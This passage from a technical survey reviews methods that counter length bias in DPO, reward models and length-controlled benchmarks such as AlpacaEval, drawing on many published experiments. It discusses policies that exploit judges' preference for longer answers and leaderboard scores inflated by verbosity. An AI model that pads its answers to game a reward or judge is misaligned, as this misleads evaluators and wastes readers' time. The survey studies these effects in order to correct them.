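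The division by length is essential to SimPO. When Meng and colleagues removed it from a run on Mistral-7B, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without the division.

SimPO's answers were still longer than DPO's in three of the four main settings, by as much as 26% on AlpacaEval 2. But a loss that ignores length doesn't determine how long outputs will be, and other teams have found SimPO's answers to be shorter than DPO's. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's replies averaged 250 tokens and SimPO's 15. In one case, the preferred reply in the data offered to provide some links, but the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 nonetheless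 preferred the SimPO model's replies to the starting model's 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, where SimPO's short outputs omitted grammatically necessary words, its win rate was 33%.

### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues keep the sum but count some tokens less. If the shorter answer in a pair has k tokens, their method, LD-DPO, replaces the log probability of each answer with

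Σ_{t ≤ k} log p(yₜ) + λ · Σ_{t > k} log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability of token t given everything before it, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives plain DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores everything past the length of the shorter answer. With λ at 0.5, answers of 150 and 100 tokens count as 125 and 100.

The discount depends only on position, so a padded opening counts in full while a useful warning at the end of a long answer counts for half. The table gives average response length in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the six models that Liu, Bai and colleagues tested. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and the others are the developers' finished assistants.

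| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 246, 7.3% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 471, 26.4% | 449, 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 194, 10.0% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 374, 39.1% | 308, 44.0% |
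| Qwen2 7B, base | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 181, 12.1% | 155, 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 430, 35.1% | 356, 40.9% |

DPO lengthened every model's answers, by 8% to 41%. LD-DPO made them slightly shorter than before training and had the highest win rate throughout, though its lead over SimPO on the Qwen2 base model was negligible. But on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, DPO shortened the answers of Qwen2 instruct from 359 tokens to 321.

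The trained assistants performed best with λ between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results, which suggests that the extra text contained some of what labellers liked in longer answers.

For Llama 3 instruct, discounting only the preferred answer in each pair cut the average length from 393 tokens to 352, as expected. Discounting only the rejected answer cut it to 351, which is odd because this weakens the push against long text. One possible reason is that a rejected answer includes its end token. Training lowers the probability of that token, which makes the policy less likely to stop there, and the discount reduces this effect.

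The ranking of methods deserves some scepticism because each team's own method tends to win. On Llama 3 instruct, SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 points in Meng and colleagues' tests but lost to it by 1.1 points in Liu, Bai and colleagues' tests. The two teams differed in their training data, judges and tuning effort. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of λ for their own method. *One Goal, Many Challenges* concludes that existing remedies either control length poorly or reduce performance.

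### Repeated rounds

Developers often run DPO several times. In each round the current policy writes new answers, a reward model or judge picks better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the new pairs with the current policy as the reference model. The penalty for moving away thus starts again from zero in every round. If the reward R stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, then after n rounds

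πₙ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(n · R(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. Three rounds have the same effect as a single round with β a third as large. In the earlier example of a reward that rises by 0.002 per token, the average answer would go from 200 tokens to 344, then 488, then 632.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, observed such growth in a 7-billion-parameter model, using a reward model to pick the preference pairs. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 1,400 characters before training and 5,600 after three rounds, when they were almost three times as long as GPT-4's and contained pointless repetition. The trained model beat GPT-4 57.6% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. When the team added Park and colleagues' penalty from the second round on, length stayed near 2,000 characters,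 the raw win rate was 50.3%, and the length-controlled rate was 50.5%.

Even with the penalty, the extra rounds did not help on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, a single round of plain DPO scored 22.1%, against 20.7% for three penalized rounds and 18.1% for three plain ones. The penalized model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72% to 66%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest training a reward model to penalize verbosity instead of length.

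After a first round of DPO on human or AI judgements, Chen and colleagues label new pairs with the policy's own implicit reward instead of an outside reward model. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward become the preferred and rejected answers. Log ratios tend to add up over a policy's own text, which does harm here because the implicit reward determines the labels. In the first set of new pairs, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one.

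Their correction changes the data and leaves the loss alone. They label the pairs with

r(x, y) − α|y|

where |y| is now the number of characters, and search for the α that brings the average difference in length closest to zero. This needs no extra training runs, since each candidate α only requires choosing again among answers that already exist. At α = 0.023, the average gap fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The table shows results after one round for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with only new pairs and with an equal mix of new pairs and pairs from the original dataset.

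| Training pairs | α | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| New only | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| New only | 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half original | 0 | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half original | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half original | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Before this round, the model's win rate was 10.7% and its length-controlled win rate was 12.7%. When the model was trained only on new pairs, the correction improved both measures, so the longer answers were worse even when the judge could reward length. Doubling α cut answers to less than half that length and removed most of the improvement.

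A gap of zero is a convenient target, but it rests on the assumption that the best of 16 answers should on average be no longer than the worst. That assumption can fail for prompts that call for detail. A zero gap also doesn't remove every effect of length. After two rounds on a Llama 3 model, the win rate doubled from 15.5% to 31.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Chen and colleagues found no further improvement after three rounds.

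## Training methods that shorten outputs

Preference tuning can shorten answers as readily as it lengthens them. In the earlier example, a reward that rose by 0.002 per token lengthened the average answer from 200 tokens to 344. If the reward falls by 0.001 per token, the same formula shortens the average to 128. Shortening only the answers that are too long is harder. Every method relies on an assumption about how long an answer should be, and the methods differ mainly in where that assumption comes from.

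### Preferring the shortest correct answer

Developers can train a model to give shorter answers by marking the shorter answer in each pair as preferred. On its own, this risks teaching the model to stop whether or not it has finished. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, plain DPO on such pairs badly damaged the model. Developers therefore mostly build these pairs from problems with checkable answers, so that the shorter answer is preferred only if it is correct.

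Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, called this kind of training "long2short" in its 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model attempts each problem several times. In the version that uses DPO, the shortest correct solution becomes the preferred answer, and longer solutions, even correct ones, become the rejected answers. If a correct solution of 600 tokens is preferred to one of 1,000, the count from the previous section gives a net push of 400 toward stopping. Most of the tokens saved come from the model's reasoning rather than the text written for the user.

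Two complete solutions usually differ in many ways besides length, and DPO trains the model on all of those differences. *Think Less, Locally* (November 2026) proposes comparing solutions that share a beginning. The method finds a point where the model's reasoning has become redundant, keeps everything before it fixed, and compares two ways of continuing. The preferred continuation is the shortest one that passes a check, and the rejected one is the original. Suppose a model solving 3x + 5 = 20 has reached x = 5 and then tests the result three more times. The shared beginning ends at x = 5, the preferred continuation states the answer, and the rejected one contains the repeated tests. This pair teaches the model when to stop rather than how to solve equations. The method drops pairs that save too few tokens and limits the number from any one question, so that a few rambling solutions don't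 dominate training.

The main danger is that the model learns to stop too soon. *SKIP* (2026) uses a reasoning step for a training pair only if an answer at an earlier step was wrong and an answer at a later step was right, which suggests the question needed some thought. When the researchers dropped the requirement for an earlier wrong answer in a test with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, reasoning became shorter in most cases, but accuracy fell significantly. They suspect that some of the extra pairs came from questions too easy to need much reasoning, and that these pairs taught the model to reason too little.

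Token counts are also a crude measure of how concise the reasoning is. *ChainPrune* (2026) sampled several correct solutions to each maths question in a training set. The solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest reasoning steps on only 34% of questions. Selecting for low token counts rewards direct solutions, but also roundabout ones written in terse notation.

None of this transfers easily to the question about sleeping better, since no program can check whether a short answer to it is complete.

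### Charging for every token

A charge per token works on any prompt and needs no special pairs. The developer subtracts α for each token, so an answer of L tokens earns

R(x, y) − α · L

In the running example, where β is 0.05 and lengths have a standard deviation of 60, the average length at the optimum becomes

200 + ((0.002 − α) / 0.05) · 60²

With α at 0.002, the length penalty cancels the bias and the average output stays at 200 tokens. With α at 0.003, the average falls to 128. Because such a small change in α affects length so much, developers have to find a good value by trial and error.

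How much answers shrink also depends on the square of the standard deviation of their length. Answers to "What is the capital of France?" might have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, and an α of 0.003 would then shorten them by 2 tokens on average. Answers to a request for a market report might have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and the same α would shorten them by 800. The penalty therefore shortens answers most on open-ended requests, where length varies most, and many of those requests need long answers.

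A fixed penalty per token reflects the reading time that each word adds, but it can outweigh the extra reward a thorough report receives for its quality. At α = 0.003, an answer that is 2,000 tokens longer than another has to score 6 points higher to offset the penalty. Reward models learn their scores from choices between pairs of answers, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 6 means that labellers pick the longer answer 99.8% of the time. Labellers disagree too often for differences that large to be common, so a long report can lose to a paragraph even if nine labellers in ten prefer the report.

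Singhal and colleagues tied their length penalty to the spread of the rewards. *ODIN* (2024), a study by researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, instead made the penalty's weight, α, an adjustable constant, because the relation between reward and length changes as the policy changes. The team started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and trained many policies with different settings. They compared the best scores from a GPT-4 judge at each average length. The penalty improved scores at a given length, so it did more than trade quality for brevity. But it did worse than a reward model trained to ignore length, which the team attributes to the fact that a penalty proportional to length can remove only a bias that is also proportional to length.

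The team also tried other adjustments to reinforcement learning. Raising β, the KL penalty coefficient, prevented excessive growth in length, but scores fell as the policy moved back toward its starting point. Limiting the largest rewards helped at some thresholds and blocked learning at others. They found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

In the experiments for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a length penalty had little effect. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty reduced the average length from 148 tokens to 144. When the reward model labelled pairs for DPO, the average fell from 254 tokens to 227. Win rates rose by about one point in both cases. A larger penalty coefficient, α, would have shortened answers more, but with drawbacks that the experiments don't measure. Park and colleagues' penalty for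 DPO is another form of the same penalty.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Training can offset a reward model's bias toward longer outputs with a length penalty, or remove the bias from the reward model itself.

ODIN's reward model has two final layers, or heads, which both read the same internal representation of the answer. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training adjusts their sum to predict labellers' choices, and adds a penalty of

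|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it exactly. A further term encourages the two heads to use different features of the answer. The length head absorbs whatever length can explain about the choices, and developers discard it before reinforcement learning begins.

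On a test set of human preferences, ODIN kept much of the ordinary reward model's preference for longer answers, even though its rewards were almost uncorrelated with length. Kendall's tau between reward and length, which measures how far the two rankings agree, fell from 0.42 with the ordinary model to 0.01 with ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN agreed with them on 82% of those pairs, but on only 45% of the pairs in which they had chosen the shorter answer. It must therefore have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A correlation computed across different prompts can miss a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

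Eight college students compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The comparison matched policies at three average lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens, and the students preferred ODIN's answers at each one, by a margin that grew with length. They had been instructed to consider brevity and directness, so they may have been less tolerant of padding than ordinary users. In this range, ODIN limited growth in length but did not make answers shorter than they were before training.

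*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports better results from changing how the reward model learns than from adding a length penalty. In one test, reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt. Models regularized more strongly against length bias ranked the shorter answers higher. Because each ranking covers a single prompt, this test avoids the problem with ODIN's correlation.

#### Fitting a curve

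ODIN measures length bias as a straight-line relation between reward and length. *Bias Fitting* allows the relation to be a curve. It first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. To find the curve, it trains a small network to predict that model's reward from the answer's length alone. It then continues training the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve stays accurate as the bias shrinks.

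The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant per-token penalty can't match that shape, because one large enough to cancel the bias among short answers penalizes long answers too much.

The researchers used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and trained on them with DPO. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

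| Reward model used for labels | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254, 61.7% | 267, 59.8% |
| With length charge | 227, 62.9% | 250, 60.0% |
| ODIN | 244, 63.2% | 214, 61.2% |
| Fitted curve | 174, 67.3% | 189, 61.6% |

The curve cut length by about 30% without lowering the win rate for either model. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so the judge could have rewarded longer answers, but it still preferred the shorter ones.

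The corrected reward model was less accurate on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer (73.6%, down from 80.7% for Qwen) and more accurate on the rest (65.7%, up from 56.9%). The researchers argue that the drop isn't a real loss, since a reward model that only counted tokens would score 100% on the first group. That is fair, but the correction, like any adjustment for length, also removes credit for useful detail. The bend at 100 tokens was found in short dialogue replies and may lie elsewhere for reports or code.

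#### Pairs that change one thing at a time

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the training data instead of the loss. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers so that only the length or only the content changed. Advice about sleep can illustrate the two kinds of rewrite:

| What stays fixed | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Go to bed at the same time every night. | One thing that really helps is going to bed at the same time each and every night. |
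| Length | Avoid coffee after lunch, because caffeine stays in the body for hours. | Drink coffee after dinner, because caffeine leaves the body within a minute. |

To find out why a reward model preferred a longer answer A to a shorter answer B, Kim and colleagues rewrite A at B's length and run the comparison again. If the model now prefers B, it had preferred A for its length. They tried several such rewrites for each of 49,861 pairs. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference.

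Each flip becomes a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They add pairs of the second kind, in which an answer beats an equally long but worse version of itself. The two answers in each of the resulting 412,286 pairs are about the same length, so preferring longer answers no longer helps predict the winner.

Kim and colleagues ran PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, once with an ordinary reward model and once with the same reward model after retraining. Using the retrained reward model shortened the average answer by 45%. The win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

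The retrained reward model probably had not learned to judge content, though. On RewardBench, a test with pairs of answers, its average accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% for the original model. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The retrained model seems to have become less biased toward long answers without getting much better at judging them, which may have been enough for a small policy whose outputs had been too long. Another weakness is that a reward model, not a person, decided that B beat the shortened A. If the shortening had removed a useful detail, A's loss would be mistaken for evidence of length bias.

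### Letting the proper length depend on the prompt

The methods described so far apply one rule to every request. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why removing length bias often makes reward models less accurate. A user may want a long answer when asking for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, but only the fact when asking what makes garlic spicy.

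Two corrections were tested on WebGPT, balancing the training data by length and ODIN. The table shows how often each reward model failed to pick the annotators' choice, with the test pairs split by whether that choice was the longer or the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Failures where annotators chose the longer answer | Failures where they chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
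| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Both corrections more than doubled the failures on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer, which Bu and colleagues call overcorrection. Most of the increase occurs because the ordinary reward model gets these pairs right largely by picking the longer answer, a shortcut the corrections remove. A reward model that ignored length and was right 58% of the time would fail on 42% of pairs whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and ODIN's failure rates are within a few points of that. But both corrected models fail more often when annotators preferred the longer answer, so they lean slightly toward short answers.

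The adaptive method keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. The final reward is

R(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

where w(x) is the third head's estimate of how much length should count for prompt x. For the garlic question it should be near zero. The reward model learns w from the same choices as everything else, so if annotators like long answers to a certain kind of question for bad reasons, w will include that too.

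Answers averaged 198 tokens before PPO. After it, they averaged 261 with the ordinary reward model, 228 with the adaptive one, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balanced data. GPT-4o compared the other three policies with the one trained on the ordinary reward. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced one won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced policy lost 56% of the time on questions where annotators had wanted the longer answer, the clearest sign that its answers were too short. The shares for each group of questions are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per group, so small differences mean little.

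The adaptive reward model was more accurate than both corrections on two other datasets and with two other base models, but in three of those four tests it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model.

#### Training on stated limits

Some prompts don't contain enough information to determine how long the response should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. The right response could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. The paper concludes that models should learn to obey a stated limit instead of guessing.

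They build the training data from ordinary preference pairs. Suppose the preferred answer has 150 words and the rejected one 100. They make two new pairs by adding a limit to the prompt:

- With a limit of 160 words, both answers comply and the 150-word answer still wins.
- With a limit of, say, 120 words, the 150-word answer breaks the limit and the 100-word answer wins.

If the shorter answer was preferred in the original pair, it is also preferred in both new pairs. The researchers made 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 original ones and trained on both sets with DPO.

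On prompts with a length limit set by the shortest of three strong models' answers, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time. Llama 2 70B exceeded it 65.8% of the time after plain DPO, but only 7.1% after training on stated limits. That training also raised its win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%, partly because answers over the limit lost automatically. With limits one-tenth as long, the model trained on stated limits still exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the plain DPO model exceeded almost all.

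When the prompt stated no length limit, the effect on length was inconsistent. The average answer grew from 211 words to 220 for Llama 2 70B and shrank from 188 to 158 for Llama 3 8B. The method lets users control length but doesn't reliably shorten answers by default.

Obeying a word limit also doesn't make an answer concise. In one example, a user asks for help with their handwriting. With a 40-word limit, the trained model recommends regular practice and attention to posture and grip. With a 20-word limit, it uses 12 words to say that it would be happy to help and gives no advice, although "practise daily and relax your grip" would have fit.

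#### One answer under two prompts

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, begin with evidence that ordinary reward models make little use of the prompt. When they replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt", the reward models still picked the human-preferred answer about 60% of the time, roughly as often as with the real prompts, and kept the same preference in about nine pairs out of ten. The reward models were sensitive to length, but when only one of two answers kept to a stated length limit, they picked that answer no more often than chance.

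The remedy, which Cai and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares one answer under two prompts instead of two answers under one prompt. It uses two kinds of comparison:

- A preferred answer of 150 words should score higher with the original prompt than with an added limit of 100 words, which it breaks.
- A rejected answer of 120 words should score higher with an added limit of 150 words, which it meets, than with the original prompt.

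The answer is identical on both sides, so the reward model can't decide the comparison by length or style and has to check the answer against the prompt. Training needs both kinds of comparison, because when Cai and colleagues left out the second, the model learned to mark down any prompt that stated a limit, even if the answer complied.

The same comparisons work in DPO. The table gives average output length and the share of comparisons each trained model won against its starting model. The column for stated limits uses an extended version of that method that includes both minimum and maximum lengths.

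| Model | DPO | DPO with length penalty | Stated limits | One answer, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 517, 33.5% | 583, 40.4% | 184, 31.7% | 208, 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 261, 28.4% | 235, 34.2% | 196, 25.7% | 228, 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 436, 46.3% | 466, 49.1% | 158, 40.2% | 202, 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 248, 42.5% | 216, 42.6% | 154, 47.9% | 205, 64.3% |

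Cai and colleagues' method shortened answers by 13% to 60% compared with plain DPO and won the most comparisons on every model. Training on stated length limits shortened answers even more but did worse than plain DPO on three of the four models. Cai and colleagues attribute the worse results to the data format, which often lets a model tell which answer should win by checking the limit and ignoring the content.

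Plain DPO is a weak baseline, since it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the starting model in all four cases. The method also roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and the team tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It is unclear why learning to obey length limits should improve answers to prompts without them. Cai and colleagues suggest that once a reward model treats length as a possible instruction in the prompt, it stops using length as a sign of quality.

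### Where each method gets its idea of the proper length

| Method | Assumption about the proper length | Reader it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct answer wins | The fewest tokens that still reach the right result | A student who needs to see the steps |
| Fixed charge per token | Text should continue only while each token adds more than α to the reward, whatever the prompt | Someone who asks for a full report |
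| ODIN | Length carries no information about quality | Someone whose question deserves detail |
| Fitted curve | The average effect of length on reward, at each length, is all bias | The same person, if detail is what made long answers score well |
| Rewritten pairs | Wording that adds no content should earn nothing | A cook who needs a warning repeated |
| Adaptive weight | Annotators' choices on similar prompts reveal it | A user who is busier than the annotators |
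| Stated limits | The user knows it and says so | A user who can't tell how much there is to know |
| One answer, two prompts | It matters when the prompt states it and otherwise shouldn't affect the score | A user who wants detail but doesn't ask for it |

Only the methods that use stated limits get information from the answer's reader. The adaptive weight comes from annotators, who have to guess what the reader needs, and the other methods rely on a rule the developer chose in advance.

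As with the variants of DPO, each team's own method usually wins. ODIN is a useful check because four later teams used it as a comparison. It shortened answers in all of their tests, by anywhere from 4% in one of the DPO runs for *Bias Fitting* to 50% in PPO runs by Kim and colleagues. Its effect on quality was even less consistent. Cai and colleagues found that ODIN raised the win rate from 40% to 45% with one reward model, Bu and colleagues found little difference, and in Kim and colleagues' runs the win rate fell from 28% to 11%. Kim and colleagues had rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model than the original, which may explain some of the drop.

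## Win rates that hold length constant

Several results in the last two sections depend on length-controlled win rates, including LD-DPO's lead over plain DPO and the near doubling of a small model's score after Kim and colleagues retrained its reward model. Researchers have to infer these win rates from verdicts on the answers a model actually wrote, because they don't have the answers it would have written at the baseline's length.

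### Taking length out of a judge's verdicts

The best-known version belongs to AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions are typical of what people typed into an early public chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, answer each instruction. A GPT-4 Turbo judge then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't adjust for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's preference much further than they probably could have exploited people's.

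To correct this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x is σ applied to the sum of three terms:

- Model: θ_m − θ_b
- Length: φ · tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s)
- Instruction: (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, θ is a model's overall strength, and s is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so the first extra paragraph matters more than the tenth. The coefficient φ describes how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In that term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ describes how much a model's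 chances depend on it.

The calculation has three steps:

1. A joint regression on all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them, estimates the difficulty of each instruction.
2. A separate regression for each model estimates its θ, φ and ψ. If a model tends to win on the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline, φ comes out positive. Because the fits are separate, adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score.
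3. The length term is set to zero, and the average of the remaining predictions over all 805 instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, so that the model and instruction terms are zero, and φ is 0.8. When its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 · tanh(1) = 0.61, and the model's chance of winning is σ(0.61) = 65%. Removing the length term gives σ(0) = 50%. At three standard deviations, the raw chance is 69% and the controlled chance is still 50%. A better model keeps the part of its lead that is not explained by length in the regression. If the model term is 0.4 and the answer is again one standard deviation longer, removing the length term lowers the chance of winning from 73% to 60%.

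The adjusted win rate keeps the properties of an ordinary one. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 30% against another, the other scores 70% against it. Dividing a win rate by length would lose these properties.

### Asking the same model to be brief or thorough

Dubois and colleagues tested the metric by giving models an extra instruction, either to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent for the concise, standard and verbose versions of each model, and the gap between the highest and lowest.

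| Model | Raw win rate | Gap | Controlled win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4, 9.2, 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8, 19.3, 22.0 | 6.2 |
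| Alpaca 7B | 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5, 5.9, 6.8 | 2.3 |

Raw win rates are easy to manipulate. A one-sentence prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 22.9% to 64.3%, and Claude 2.1 with the verbose prompt overtook the June 2023 GPT-4 with its standard prompt. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 70% with a prompt that asked for a relevant, logical and "richly detailed" answer.

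Controlling for length nearly closes the gap in win rate between the concise and verbose prompts for Mixtral and closes most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other four models, the gap in percentage points shrinks only a little or grows. Dubois and colleagues report that variation drops from about 25% to 10%, but they divide the variation by the average score, which rises after the adjustment, so their figures exaggerate the drop. Percentage points can understate it, because they make changes near zero look small. Switching from the concise to the verbose prompt multiplied Claude 2.1's odds of winning by 3.2 before the adjustment and by 2.0 after it. The length-controlled win rate is therefore harder to game than the raw one, but a developer could still gain five points for Claude 2.1 by asking it for more detail.

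The remaining deficit could be bias that the regression missed or content that the concise answers left out. There is reason to expect some missed bias, because when a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's on nearly every instruction, the length term is almost constant and the regression can't easily separate it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of φ, so in such cases the regression attributes most of the deficit to weakness in the model. The June 2023 GPT-4 may be an example, since its answers averaged 1,140 characters with the standard prompt, compared with 2,049 for the baseline.

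It is also plausible that the concise answers scored lower because they left out content. For GPT-4 Turbo, the verbose prompt raised the controlled score by only 1.6 points, while the concise prompt lowered it by 8.1. If the drop came only from a preference for length that the metric failed to remove, we would expect a larger gain from the verbose prompt, which raised the raw score by 14.3 points. Telling a model to include all the necessary information doesn't guarantee that it will. But nobody checked the concise answers for omissions, and win rates alone can't show how much of the 8.1-point drop reflects worse answers.

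On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 GPT-4 rose 20 places. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF. One of these, a version of Mistral tuned with DPO, fell eight places. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters and were chosen by best-of-16 selection. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the idea that developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

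They also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction, although the evidence that the rise wasn't due to chance was borderline (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking they used had no correction for length. The closer match suggests that the GPT-4 judge was more influenced by length than Arena's voters were, but it doesn't show how much of the voters' own preference for length was bias.

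### Whether length is only a side channel

The method assumes that a model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answer and indirectly through the answer's length. Deleting the length term removes the indirect effect, which is right if the judge rewards word count itself. But if, as Hu and colleagues argue, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, φ captures the value of that information and the model loses credit for it.

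The length-controlled win rate is also an estimate for answers that no model wrote. The regression assumes that the June 2023 GPT-4 could nearly double the length of its answers, to match GPT-4 Turbo's, without lowering their quality, but the added text might have made them worse. Dubois and colleagues list the aim of controlling for length as a simplification, because it presupposes that users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. The baseline length is also arbitrary, since it is just how much one model wrote in 2023.

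For a developer who wants concise answers, the more serious limitation is that length control removes a penalty for brevity without adding a reward. If two models give the same information, one in 100 words and the other in 300, a perfect adjustment gives them the same score, even though the shorter answer saves every reader most of a minute.

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by changing the reference answer. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has several reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, each in a different 200-word length range. The judge compares a 150-word answer with a reference of up to 200 words, and a 700-word answer with a reference of between 600 and 800. Because both texts are real and similar in length, nobody has to estimate how a longer or shorter version would have done.

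DPO raised the win rate of Tülu 2, a family of open models, on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca at all three sizes tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The gain was larger on AlpacaEval. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from longer answers, and part remained when the reference was of similar length. The tweet described earlier illustrates what matching lengths is supposed to do, though it is only one example. GPT-4 and people disagreed when one answer was much longer, but they chose the same answer when AdapAlpaca supplied a reference of similar length.

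Matching also has a drawback, because the references differ in strength. In Hu and colleagues' tests, references of 600 to 800 words beat GPT-4's usual answers 71% of the time, while those of up to 200 words did so only 21% of the time. A long-winded model is compared with much stronger references than a terse one, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the same thing for both. AdapAlpaca also can't detect an answer of the wrong length, because it would compare a 700-word answer about the capital of France with a reference of similar length.

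### Style control on human votes

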